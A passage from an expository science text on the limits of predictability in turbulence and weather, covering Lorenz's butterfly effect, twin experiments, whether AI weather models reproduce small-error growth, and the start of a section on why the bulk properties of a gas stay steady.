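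Mathematicians have proved the opposite of Lorenz's claim for two-dimensional fluids with viscosity. Olga Ladyzhenskaya showed that the later error is never more than a constant times the starting error, so a small enough starting error allows a forecast of any length. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two results by showing that this constant grows exponentially with the squared velocity gradients in the flow. When the spectrum is shallower than k⁻³, those gradients are mostly in the smallest eddies. A model with finer resolution includes more of these eddies, so the constant rises and the starting error has to shrink exponentially to compensate. But finer resolution reduces the starting error only as a power of the grid size. The constant stops rising only when the model resolves the eddies that viscosity destroys, and weather models are seven or eight powers of ten away from resolving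 them.

Nobody has proved either result for three-dimensional fluids. The question is related to an unsolved problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a Millennium Prize. Palmer calls the conjectured behaviour a singular limit and explains it with an analogy from Michael Berry, whose electron example appeared earlier. Someone who bites into an apple and finds half a maggot has eaten the other half. The smaller the piece they find, the more they have eaten, but finding no maggot at all probably means there never was one. Similarly, forecasts with ever smaller errors would all fail at about the same time, and only an error of exactly zero would remove the limit on how far ahead they can predict.

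### A growth rate that depends on size

The finite-size Lyapunov exponent, λ(δ), is the growth rate of an error as a function of its current size δ. To measure it, a researcher starts many pairs of runs that differ by δ and records how long each pair takes to differ by rδ for the first time, where r is a modest factor such as 2. If the average time is ⟨τ⟩, then

λ(δ) = ln r / ⟨τ⟩

Valadão and colleagues derive two regimes for turbulence. Here τ_η and u_η are the turnover time and speed of the smallest eddies, and U is the speed of the largest:

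λ(δ) ≈ 1/τ_η when δ is much smaller than u_η
λ(δ) ≈ ε/δ² when δ is between u_η and U

Tiny errors grow at a constant rate, the ordinary Lyapunov exponent. A larger velocity error, of size δ, has already saturated every eddy slower than δ, so it grows at the pace of the eddies whose speed is about δ. By Kolmogorov's formulas, these eddies turn over in a time δ²/ε, where ε is the rate of energy dissipation per unit mass.

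In the 10 m/s wind, where ε is 1, an error of 10 cm/s grows at a rate that would double it in 7 milliseconds. At 1 m/s the doubling time is 0.7 seconds, and at 5 m/s it is 17 seconds. Adding up the time spent at each size gives the horizon in the upper regime:

T ≈ (Δ² − δ₀²)/ε

If the tolerance is 10 m/s, a starting error of 1 m/s gives a forecast of 99 seconds, and reducing that error to 10 cm/s adds only one second. Lilly's sum gave 270 seconds for the same wind, but both estimates ignore numerical factors of order one, so closer agreement can't be expected. The forecast time also doesn't depend on the viscosity. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* lists this among the main predictions of Lorenz's approach, along with errors that grow as a power of time instead of exponentially.

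Valadão and colleagues confirmed both regimes in a shell model. Such a model represents all eddies of one size by a single complex number, which interacts only with the numbers for neighbouring sizes. It has no spatial layout, but it can cover a far wider range of scales than any full simulation.

Evidence from real air is harder to get, because nobody can restart a wind tunnel from the same state with one small change. Granero Belinchon and colleagues looked for moments when the flow nearly repeated itself. Lorenz had tried this with weather maps but had too little data. They used 1,000 seconds of wind speed measurements, taken 25,000 times a second at one point in a French tunnel. For each set of three successive readings, they searched another part of the record for the 50 most similar sets and tracked how these drifted apart. The difference grew exponentially at first, then as a power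 of time, and finally levelled off. The closest matches diverged fastest in relative terms, as Lorenz had expected.

The measurements match the theory only qualitatively. Three readings of one velocity component are far too few to determine the state of the flow, although the same stages appeared with ten and fifteen readings. The measured growth rates also varied with the starting error within each regime, which Granero Belinchon and colleagues attribute to the rare violent bursts in turbulence.

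### From storm clouds to weather systems

At scales above a kilometre or so, other processes matter besides eddies. Clouds release heat, and the Earth's rotation steers the wind. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) summarise how a tiny error spreads through these larger scales, using a three-stage account that Fuqing Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2007.

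Small differences first grow in storm clouds. When moist air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which makes the air more buoyant, so it rises faster. A slight difference in temperature or humidity can determine whether a cloud breaks through a layer of warmer air or stops beneath it. Each storm also changes the air in which the next ones form. Within 6 to 12 hours, two simulations that started nearly identical have unrelated cloud patterns.

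The difference then spreads beyond the clouds. A storm in a new place heats the air there, which pushes the surrounding air up, down and sideways. Gravity pulls the displaced air back towards its old level, but the air overshoots, and the resulting gravity waves carry the disturbance outwards like ripples on a pond. As the waves move away, the Earth's rotation turns the air they leave behind until the sideways push of the rotation balances the difference in pressure, which is called geostrophic balance. This leaves a small, lasting difference in the large-scale pressure and wind.

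From there the large-scale flow amplifies the difference. Low-pressure systems grow by drawing on the temperature contrast between warm and cold air masses, and a slightly shifted system grows slightly differently. The difference spreads to larger and larger patterns. In simulations, even the planetary-scale patterns of the two runs are unrelated after about two weeks.

Selz and Craig show this process in a conventional weather model, which they use as a benchmark for AI models. They started five runs from the weather on 26 June 2021, a day with strong storms over North America. The runs' starting conditions differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement uncertainty. On a 2.5 km grid, fine enough to represent storm clouds directly, the differences grew quickly where there were storms and then spread. Palmer notes that a coarser version of the model showed the same rapid growth, but weaker.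 The early growth therefore depends on how well a model represents clouds, so its exact speed is uncertain.

Errors in today's forecasts skip the first two stages because they start out large enough at the scale of weather systems to grow there directly. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that growth from small scales would dominate only if starting errors fell to about 10% of their present size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) simulated two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They therefore suggest that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit regional forecasts more than errors that grow from the smallest scales.

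### Noise from molecules

Even if the measurements were perfect and no butterfly flapped its wings, the molecules of the air would still move at random. In the 10 m/s wind, this thermal motion gives a parcel of air the size of the smallest eddies a random velocity of about 0.016 mm/s. That is nearly 4,000 times slower than the eddy's own motion, but a disturbance growing at the Lyapunov rate reaches the eddy's speed in about 0.03 seconds. The error then spreads to larger eddies as any other error would.

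This should make the horizon of a turbulent flow independent of the size of the noise, and physicists call the extreme form of that behaviour spontaneous stochasticity. A simpler case, which Valadão and colleagues use to explain it, is a pair of particles drifting in the wind. The gap r between them widens at the speed of eddies of size r:

dr/dt = (εr)^(1/3)

If the particles start at the same point, the equation has a solution in which they stay together forever, with r = 0. It also has the solution r = (⅔ε^(1/3)t)^(3/2), in which particles in the 10 m/s wind are more than 500 m apart after 100 seconds. The equation does not determine which happens. Lewis Fry Richardson found the corresponding law in 1926 from balloons released into turbulent air. The square of the distance between them grew as the cube of time.

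Real air has viscosity, which smooths the flow at the smallest scales and makes the solution unique again. Particles at exactly the same point would then stay together if nothing else disturbed them, but thermal motion always does. Once they are a fraction of a millimetre apart, they follow the widening solution. Something similar may apply to the whole flow. The Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can have many solutions from one starting state, and noise too weak to matter directly would determine which one the flow follows.

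Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, tested this in a shell model with values typical of the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, with a wind of 3.4 m/s. All their runs began in exactly the same state and differed only in the thermal noise. The smallest eddies became unrelated first, and the randomness then spread upwards through the scales like a wave. Above about 10 cm, eddies of size ℓ became random after

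t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3)

which is 3.4 turnover times. For ε = 0.04 W/kg, the value they used, eddies of 10 cm become random in about 2 seconds and eddies of 1 km in about 17 minutes.

The strength of the noise doesn't appear in this formula. In an ordinary chaotic system, weaker noise would delay the randomness. Here it would do so only below a threshold that Bandak and colleagues estimate at roughly e^(−√Re), or about 10⁻⁶⁶⁰⁰ for this air. Thermal noise has a strength of about 10⁻³⁹ in the equations, far above that threshold.

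They also found that the distribution of outcomes settles into a fixed form as the Reynolds number rises. Two different kinds of noise produced the same distribution, and its spread was 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than thermal motion could produce directly at that scale. Single runs were unpredictable, but the statistics of the ensemble were predictable after a short time, whereas in ordinary chaos such universal statistics emerge only in the long run.

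These results come from a shell model, and Bandak and colleagues say that other work will have to confirm them for real fluids. Full simulations of a fluid with thermal noise have only reached Reynolds numbers of about 500 in flows at ordinary speeds, compared with 2 × 10⁸ in the air that Bandak and colleagues considered.

### The literal butterfly

This doesn't settle whether a real butterfly can affect the weather. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) said that it can't, in a letter to *Physics Today* responding to Palmer's article. Pielke's *Can a Butterfly in Brazil Really Cause a Tornado in Texas?* excerpts the fuller version of their argument, which is about energy. They argue that a disturbance can grow or travel far only if it gains energy of motion faster than viscosity removes it. Viscosity dominates at scales of about 0.1 to 10 mm. A wing flap is close to 10 mm in size, so its motion turns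 into heat almost at once, but a thunderstorm in Brazil is large enough to draw energy from its surroundings and affect the weather far away. They don't know how large a disturbance must be to overcome viscosity.

In the National Geographic article *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon*, Pielke said the answer is "a categorical NO". Shen was more careful, calling the butterfly a metaphor that nobody has proved or disproved.

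Palmer replied that the letter's model is plausible but heuristic, and that no rigorous proof or disproof exists. He pointed to work by Bandak and colleagues suggesting that large-scale flows may be sensitive to individual molecules, and so to butterflies as well.

Part of the disagreement is about what would count as an effect. Viscosity stops the motion of the air that the butterfly's wing pushed, but a tornado doesn't need the butterfly's energy because it draws its own from warm, moist air and the surrounding winds. The open question is whether the difference between an atmosphere with the flap and one without it also disappears, since a difference can become extremely small and still grow later.

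Valadão and colleagues tested this in their shell model in 2026. The model doesn't represent location, so they could not put a flap at one spot. Instead they disturbed only eddies smaller than those at which viscosity takes over, and followed the typical strength of the disturbance over 1,000 runs. At first it weakened at a rate of νk², so a disturbance in eddies a tenth the size fades a hundred times as fast. It reached its minimum after about 8.5 turnover times of the smallest eddies, or some 0.03 seconds in the 10 m/s wind. By then it could be several powers of ten weaker than at the start. What remained had spread into patterns that the flow amplifies, and from there it grew exponentially. The smaller the eddies first disturbed, the longer the disturbance took to regain its original strength.

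Pielke and his colleagues are right about the first moments after a disturbance, at least in this model, but their conclusion does not follow, because even a disturbance that viscosity almost wipes out eventually grows as long as the equations contain no noise.

Valadão and colleagues repeated the experiment with different thermal noise, the random motion of molecules, in the two runs of each pair. This time, the difference shrank only to the level of the noise, then grew as it did between runs with no flap. If air behaves the same way, a flap can still lead to different storms weeks later, but so can the random motion of the molecules around it. Nobody could trace a particular tornado back to a particular butterfly, even with perfect instruments, because the flap's effect would be indistinguishable from thermal noise within a fraction of a second.

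## How many days ahead weather can be predicted

Forecasts of the large weather systems outside the tropics are useful for about ten days. Most estimates suggest that better measurements could extend this to around two weeks. In 2026, a study using an AI weather model reported accurate forecasts almost a month ahead, but these were made with knowledge of the outcome. These figures are hard to compare because researchers use different tests to decide when a forecast has failed.

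### How to measure a horizon

A common test uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. This height is around 5.5 km, and its highs and lows follow the large weather systems. Part of the pattern is the same every year, so the test uses only departures from the seasonal normal. If f is the forecast departure at some place and o is the observed one, the anomaly correlation is

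ACC = ⟨fo⟩ / √(⟨f²⟩⟨o²⟩)

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the map. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a random map from the same season scores about 0. By convention, a forecast is useful as long as it scores above 0.6.

That threshold is fairly lenient. If the forecast and observed departures from the seasonal normal have the same variance σ², the mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − ACC). A random map has an error of 2σ². At an ACC of 0.6 the error is 0.8σ², only slightly better than the σ² from predicting the seasonal normal everywhere.

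Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) report in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that, by this test, forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) model reached about ten days ahead in 2018, up from seven days thirty years earlier. They call this the practical limit, because it depends on the errors in today's measurements and models. The intrinsic limit is how far ahead a nearly perfect model could forecast from nearly perfect measurements.

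Nobody has such a model or such measurements, so researchers estimate the intrinsic limit with twin experiments. They run one model twice from slightly different starting states and treat one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast, which makes the model perfect by construction. The difference between the runs grows until it saturates, or levels off, at the typical difference between two random states. Saturation comes later than the 0.6 threshold, at which the squared error is 40% of its final value. Two researchers with identical error curves can therefore report horizons that are days apart if one uses the threshold and the other uses saturation.

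### Estimates from physics-based models

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 argument about eddies. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, errors grow roughly sevenfold in two weeks, and each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by five days. Lorenz's limit was also about two weeks, but better measurements could not extend it.

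Bo-Wen Shen and colleagues have since argued that Lorenz's 1969 model illustrates the limit on weather prediction well but is a poor source for the number of days. It leaves out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive low-pressure systems. Later estimates therefore come from full weather models.

Zhang and colleagues used the ECMWF model on its 9 km grid. They ran two ensembles of ten 20-day forecasts from each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The starting states differed by today's measurement uncertainty in one ensemble and by a tenth of it in the other. They also ran one pair of forecasts with nearly identical starting states in an American model with a 3 km grid. The tenfold reduction in starting error extended useful forecasts by up to five days, to about 15 days.

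One of these forecasts started on 24 December 2015, shortly before a cold surge hit northern Europe. Fifteen days ahead, the main forecast missed the cold. A second run, whose starting state differed by a tenth of today's uncertainty, predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States. Temperatures there were normal or slightly above. In a statement from Penn State, Zhang put the limit at about two weeks on average.

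Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned the method, partly because the model has errors. Sun and colleagues (2020) answered in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* that this concern does not apply to an intrinsic limit, which by definition assumes a perfect model. But the rate of error growth still comes from the model, and if small errors grow too fast in the model, the estimated limit for the real atmosphere will be too short.

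Lorenz's claim implies that each tenfold reduction in starting error gains fewer days than the last. Comparing two error sizes can't test this either, because a single tenfold reduction would gain several days under ordinary exponential growth too. Selz and Craig tested it with ICON, the German physics-based model from their storm-cloud experiment. They used ten sizes of starting error, from today's uncertainty down to a thousandth of it, and ran each ensemble for 45 days. They counted a forecast as ended when the energy of the wind differences reached a quarter of its saturated value. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.75, a stricter standard than 0.6.

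Each halving of the error extended the horizon by the same amount of time until the error was about a tenth of today's uncertainty. Further halvings added less time, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

This is because the differences grow fastest in the first hours. On ICON's finest grid, their energy rose about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, doubling every 43 minutes. After about two days, it was doubling only about once a day. Reducing wind errors a thousandfold reduces their energy a millionfold, so half a day of growth in and around storms cancelled most of the improvement.

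Falko Judt's twin experiments with another global model gave longer horizons. Vonich and Hakim report that the differences between the runs levelled off after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Judt's 17 days is longer than the 12 to 13 days in ICON at least partly because it uses a different criterion, full saturation.

Ensembles can be useful further ahead than any single forecast, because averaging the runs removes details on which they disagree. Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher estimated in 2015 that ensemble forecasts have some skill up to about 23 days ahead.

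| Estimate | Starting error | Sign that the forecast has failed | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF forecasts in 2018 | today's measurements | correlation with real weather below 0.6 | about 10 days |
| Selz and Craig, ICON | down to a thousandth of today's | difference energy at 25% of saturation | 12–13 days |
| Zhang and colleagues | a tenth of today's | ensemble spread close to saturation | about 15 days |
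| Judt, mid-latitudes | very small | difference levels off | 17 days |
| Judt, tropics | very small | difference levels off | over 20 days |
| Buizza and Leutbecher, ensembles | measurements of the time | no skill left | about 23 days |

The two-week limit applies to forecasts of the pattern of highs and lows on a particular day in the mid-latitudes. Individual thunderstorms become unpredictable much sooner, and Zhang and colleagues saw far less room to improve forecasts of them. Forecasts of seasonal averages can reach further ahead.

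Researchers sometimes estimate a limit by fitting a curve to the growth of the total error, usually the logistic equation, dε/dt = λε(1 − ε/L), where ε is the energy of the error and L is its saturated value. Peña (2026), in *When is logistic error growth a spectral reduction?*, gives an exact example in which two different patterns of error growth produce the same logistic curve for the total. The example divides the error between two ranges of eddy size. In one version the error grows equally fast in both ranges, while in the other it starts out growing nine times as fast in one range as in the other. A good fit is therefore no evidence that errors spread from small scales to large ones. Researchers have to check that by measuring the error at each scale, as Selz and Craig did.

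### Forecasts tuned to a known future

An AI weather model is a neural network that learns from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its present state. Repeating this step gives a longer forecast. These models make a different kind of experiment practical, because a computer can work backwards through the network to calculate how each number in the starting state affects the error many days later.

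Vonich and Hakim used this to search for the starting states that gave the most accurate forecasts. They used a small version of GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecast model. They first ran a two-day forecast from the ERA5 state, compared it with what happened, and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error. After 100 adjustments, they lengthened the forecast by three days, and they repeated this process until it covered two weeks.

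They did this for midnight and noon on every day of 2020, a year that was not in GraphCast's training data. In these 732 runs, tuning reduced the mean squared error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every run. The typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error, fell by a little under two-thirds on average. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors.

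Vonich and Hakim continued tuning up to 32 days for 61 of the starting dates. The anomaly correlation of these forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. They conclude that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable for at least a month.

This is compatible with the two-week limit, because a starting state that leads to the right outcome can exist even if all its neighbours diverge from it. In the logistic map, for example, trajectories that start at 0.3 and 0.3000000001 are unrelated after 32 steps. Suppose someone doesn't know the starting value but later learns, for each of the first 33 values, whether it was above or below ½. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, so together they determine the starting value to roughly one part in ten billion. A run from that value follows the true trajectory for about 30 steps. Finding the value this way doesn't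 make the map less chaotic, and it doesn't help a forecaster at step 0, who doesn't have the later observations.

GraphCast is chaotic in the same way. When Vonich and Hakim ran it twice from slightly different states, the difference shrank at first and then doubled about once a day. At that rate, it grows more than a hundred-million-fold in 27 days. Ordinary 32-bit numbers hold only about seven digits, too few to specify a starting state that precisely. Tuning the starting state with 32-bit numbers stopped helping at about two weeks, and the 61 longer runs needed 64-bit numbers.

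Twin experiments measure how long nearby states stay alike, while Vonich and Hakim measured how far ahead a change to the starting state can still improve one particular forecast.

There may still be a conflict with Lorenz. The points of GraphCast's grid are about 110 km apart, so a tuned starting state contains no individual storm clouds. Yet such a state can lead to the right weather after four weeks, which is hard to explain if errors in clouds spoil the large-scale pattern within two. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small scales may have only a weak effect on large ones.

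Another explanation is that tuning compensates for the missing clouds. The tuning procedure uses the outcome, which already includes everything the clouds did to the weather. The starting state has around ten million adjustable numbers, so tuning could slightly change the large-scale winds to imitate the later effect of a storm.

A twin experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would run a model that represents storm clouds twice, starting with the same large-scale weather but slightly different clouds. After three weeks, the weather in the two runs would differ. If researchers could tune GraphCast to follow either run equally well, its success with the weather of 2020 would not be evidence that clouds matter little.

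Vonich and Hakim also gave their 732 tuned states to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, because a starting state closer to the real atmosphere should improve forecasts in any good model. The tuned states reduced Pangu-Weather's squared error most at four days, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. The shortfall is partly because Pangu-Weather uses one starting time rather than GraphCast's two and has no input for vertical wind. But Vonich and Hakim accept that the tuned states also correct errors specific to GraphCast. Their earlier study of the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest had found similar gains in both models, but the larger sample did not confirm this.

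In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state unchanged and made small corrections to GraphCast instead. The forecasts improved about as much as before, so we can't tell from an improvement whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

They then tried to separate the two by adjusting both at once and accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The gap between the two models' average improvements narrowed from 64% to 10%. This is promising, but some of the agreement was built in, because the procedure selected changes by their effect on Pangu-Weather's forecasts for the same ten days. Testing the changes on a third model not used in the tuning would be fairer.

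### How small errors grow in AI models

A model can help determine the atmosphere's intrinsic limit only if tiny errors grow in it as they do in the atmosphere. Selz and Craig tested this for six AI models: Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and GenCast. They started each from the same weather as ICON, with initial differences of 0.1% of today's measurement uncertainty. None consistently reproduced the error growth in ICON.

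In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, the differences grew slowly from the start, at the pace of large weather systems. The same happened in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM when run on ordinary processors (CPUs). Each reduction of the starting error by the same factor extended these forecasts by the same amount, with no sign of a limit. If the energy of an error doubles once a day, reducing the error a thousandfold adds about 20 days.

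Small differences did grow faster early on in GraphCast and GenCast, and in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on graphics processors (GPUs). GraphCast and NeuralGCM also showed a clear prediction limit, at 15 to 17 days. But this growth came from numerical noise, which Selz and Craig attribute mainly to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The early differences were spread over the whole map, whereas in ICON they appeared where it was raining. At small scales, they also stopped growing at less than a tenth of the physically expected level. Running the models on a CPU removed the noise from FourCastNet and NeuralGCM and reduced it in GraphCast. The apparent limit therefore depends on the computer and can't be used to estimate the atmosphere's limit.

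These models can still forecast well. After about two days, differences grew at a similar rate in all of them and in ICON, and initial errors as large as today's grow at that rate from the start. How a model handles much smaller errors therefore cannot be judged from its accuracy in daily forecasting.

Selz and Craig blame the training data, which are reconstructions of past weather with errors about a thousand times as large as the differences in the experiment. Training a network to minimise its average error on such data favours giving nearly the same forecast for two nearly identical states.

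Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues also blame the data in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), but for a different reason. Training data for AI weather models are coarse-grained, meaning they leave out small or fast motions and some variables. If errors grow fastest in the missing motions, a network can't learn that growth.

They tested this on a simple system that Lorenz introduced in 1996, with eight slow variables for the large-scale flow and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. They trained networks of identical design on different selections of data. In networks trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables, errors grew at a constant, moderate rate, and the Lyapunov exponent was about eight times too small. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors, but their errors in forecasting the slow variables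 were about seven times as large.

The rapid growth was also missing from AI models that learned from a simulated atmosphere. All the networks minimised the same kind of average error, and the simulated data contained no measurement errors. This result therefore favours coarse-graining over errors in reconstructed weather as the explanation.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a further sign that AI models learn a smoother system than the real one. A physics-based model run backwards in time soon fails, because reversing friction makes small errors grow very quickly. But a network they trained on ERA5 to step backwards reconstructed earlier weather with a correlation above 0.6 for 6.5 days. A matching network that stepped forwards stayed above that level for 9.1 days.

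The next tests used Pangu-Weather itself, which consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecast skill stayed above 0.6 for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network. Small errors also grew faster with the shorter step, beginning at small scales and spreading to larger ones, much as Lorenz described.

The fall from 9.3 to 2.0 days does not measure how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. The 1-hour network takes 240 steps to make a ten-day forecast and the 24-hour network takes ten, so the 1-hour network's errors have many more chances to build up. Selz and Craig point out that the shorter steps are less accurate and were meant only to fill gaps between longer ones. Short steps need not ruin a forecast, since the ECMWF model in Zhang's experiments advanced 450 seconds at a time and was still useful for about ten days.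 The 1-hour network also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and its early errors did not always grow where it rained, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect in it.

Jeremy Leung (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, calls the absence of the butterfly effect in these models controversial. In Leung's experiments, small changes to the starting state could alter Pangu-Weather's forecast for Typhoon Khanun, which followed a zigzag path in 2023. This is evidence of sensitive dependence, which Selz and Craig don't dispute. A finite limit on prediction also requires smaller errors to grow faster, which one sensitive typhoon forecast can't establish.

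Vonich and Hakim consider it possible that the AI models are right and the physics-based ones wrong, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that disagreement with a physics-based model doesn't by itself make an AI model wrong. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more on this question, with good reason. The AI models' training data are far too imprecise to show how two almost identical states of the atmosphere drift apart, so an AI model forecasting such a case extrapolates from much larger differences.

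The physics-based evidence also has gaps. Nobody can check a twin experiment against the real atmosphere. ICON's finest grid required too much computing for 45-day runs, so its limit of 12 to 13 days comes from coarser versions with simplified storm clouds, all started from a single date. Even so, about two weeks remains the best-supported estimate for the mid-latitudes, since several physics-based models give similar horizons and ICON shows the diminishing returns that Lorenz predicted. Forecasts issued in advance that regularly stayed above 0.6 for three weeks would be strong evidence against this estimate. Vonich and Hakim can't yet produce such forecasts, because their method uses the following weeks' weather to find the right starting state.

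## Why bulk properties of matter stay steady

A thermometer and a pressure gauge in a sealed, insulated room show the same readings day after day, even though the path of each air molecule becomes unpredictable within nanoseconds. The air outside obeys the same laws, but weather forecasts fail after about two weeks.

The readings stay steady for three reasons. Collisions between molecules cannot change the total energy. The gauges respond to so many molecules at once that individual differences cancel. Nearly all the arrangements of molecules possible at the room's energy and volume would produce the same readings.

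### What collisions leave unchanged

Suppose two molecules of equal mass collide elastically, with velocities v and w before the collision and v′ and w′ after it. Then

v + w = v′ + w′
|v|² + |w|² = |v′|² + |w′|²

so the pair keeps its total momentum and its total energy. Collisions preserve very little else. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, list the functions of velocity whose sum stays the same in every collision. They are a constant (which counts the molecules), the components of v, |v|², and combinations of these. The number of molecules faster than 1 km/s is not on the list, and collisions change it constantly.

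In a dilute gas of hard balls, the temperature is proportional to the energy per molecule, and the pressure is two-thirds of the energy per unit volume. Neither can drift while the energy, volume and number of molecules stay fixed.

Conservation also slows changes within the gas, because energy can leave a region only by crossing its boundary. In still air, conduction takes roughly five seconds to even out a temperature difference across a centimetre, and about 14 hours across a metre. No conservation law preserves an unusual mix of molecular speeds, so it disappears after a few collisions, or about a nanosecond. From then on, the density, flow velocity and temperature at each place describe the gas almost completely, which is why the equations of fluid flow need no other variables.

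But conservation alone would allow all the air to gather in one corner of the room, because its total energy could stay the same.

### Averaging over molecules

If N independent quantities each have variance σ², their mean has variance σ²/N. This is a quantitative form of the law of large numbers. The same scaling appeared earlier with the logistic map, where the average was over successive steps instead of molecules.

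Molecules move in and out of a cubic centimetre in the middle of the room, and each molecule in the room has the same small chance of being inside it at a given moment. If their positions are independent, the number inside has a variance equal to its mean N, so its standard deviation is √N. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, N is about 2.5 × 10¹⁹, so the standard deviation is about 5 billion molecules, a relative fluctuation of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

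| Side of the cube | Molecules inside | Relative fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 mm | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 micrometre | 25 million | 0.02% |
| 100 nanometres | 25,000 | 0.6% |
| 10 nanometres | 25 | 20% |

Fluctuations across a few hundred nanometres have a visible effect. They scatter sunlight, blue light more than red, and this makes the sky blue.

Suppose a second room is identical except for a tiny shift in one molecule. Once the two gases have become unrelated, their counts for the same cubic centimetre typically differ by about 7 billion molecules, or three parts in ten billion. This is also the typical difference between any two rooms at the same temperature and pressure. The shift changes the count, but by too little for any practical gauge to detect. A change of one part in a million would require the count to stray 5,000 standard deviations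 from its mean, and the odds against that are a number with 5.4 million digits to one.

### Nearly all states look alike

Averaging relies on independence, which is an assumption about probabilities. But the molecules in the room have one particular arrangement, which is not random. In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann addressed this problem by comparing volumes in phase space.

The possible states of a gas with a given energy form a surface in phase space. States that give the same reading on every gauge make up a macrostate. The Boltzmann entropy of a macrostate is S = k log |Γ|, where |Γ| is its volume and k is a constant. *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* stresses that these volumes differ vastly. The equilibrium macrostate of a gas covers nearly the whole surface, according to *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*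 (2013).

The table shows how quickly this dominance develops for molecules in a box. It gives the share of arrangements in which fewer than 40% or more than 60% of the molecules are in the left half.

| Molecules | Share of lopsided arrangements |
|---|---|
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | one in a number with about 2 × 10¹⁷ digits |

Physicists call a property typical if all but a negligible share of states have it. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) uses the digits of π to distinguish typicality from probability. The digits are fixed, but they look random because most sequences of digits do. Similarly, a gas in one definite state has a steady pressure because almost every state with the same energy and volume gives a steady pressure.

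*Microscopic Origins of Macroscopic Behavior* (2021) calls explanations of irreversible behaviour that rest on chaotic mixing "unnecessary, misguided or misleading", because systems with only a few variables also mix. In the logistic map, which has one variable, an ensemble of trajectories settles into the invariant density, but a single trajectory jumps about forever. A single sample of gas does settle, and *From Time-symmetric Microscopic Dynamics to Time-asymmetric Macroscopic Behavior* (2007) attributes the difference to the gas's large number of atoms. As that number grows, the share of states whose entropy would fall over a given period shrinks exponentially.

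How the molecules move still matters, because a gas that starts outside the equilibrium region may not reach it, even though the region is huge. If the molecules all started at 500 m/s and never collided with each other, only bouncing off smooth, rigid walls, they would all keep that speed forever, even though almost all states have a wide spread of speeds.

*Boltzmann, Gibbs and the Concept of Equilibrium* (2007) argues that a rise in entropy is too narrow a test, and that the entropy should also stay near its maximum most of the time, with only small fluctuations. Its example is the Kac ring, a circle of 10,000 spins that each point up or down. At every step all the spins move one place round, and any spin that passes a marker flips. The system is not chaotic, yet if the markers are scattered at random, a ring that starts with all spins up soon has about half of them down and stays near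 that mixture for a long time. If a marker stands at every second place, all the spins point down after two steps and up again after four, and the ring never settles. Chaos is therefore not necessary for steady averages, but the rules of motion have to break up regular patterns somehow, as collisions do in a gas.

*Justifying Typicality Measures* also discusses why states should be counted by volume. The usual reason is that the motion preserves volume, so a set of states with a tiny volume still has a tiny volume later. The result is also not very sensitive to the choice of measure. To make lopsided arrangements common in a cubic centimetre of air, another measure would have to increase their weight by a factor with about 2 × 10¹⁷ digits.

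### From colliding molecules to a law for averages

So far this explains a gas in equilibrium. A gas that is still settling follows equations too, and these contain only averages. A law of this kind is closed, meaning that the present averages determine the later ones, with no need to know what any single molecule is doing. Boltzmann wrote one down in 1872. Let f(t, x, v) be the density of molecules at place x with velocity v at time t. Then

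∂f/∂t + v·∇f = ∫∫ [f(v′)f(w′) − f(v)f(w)] ((v−w)·ω)₊ dω dw

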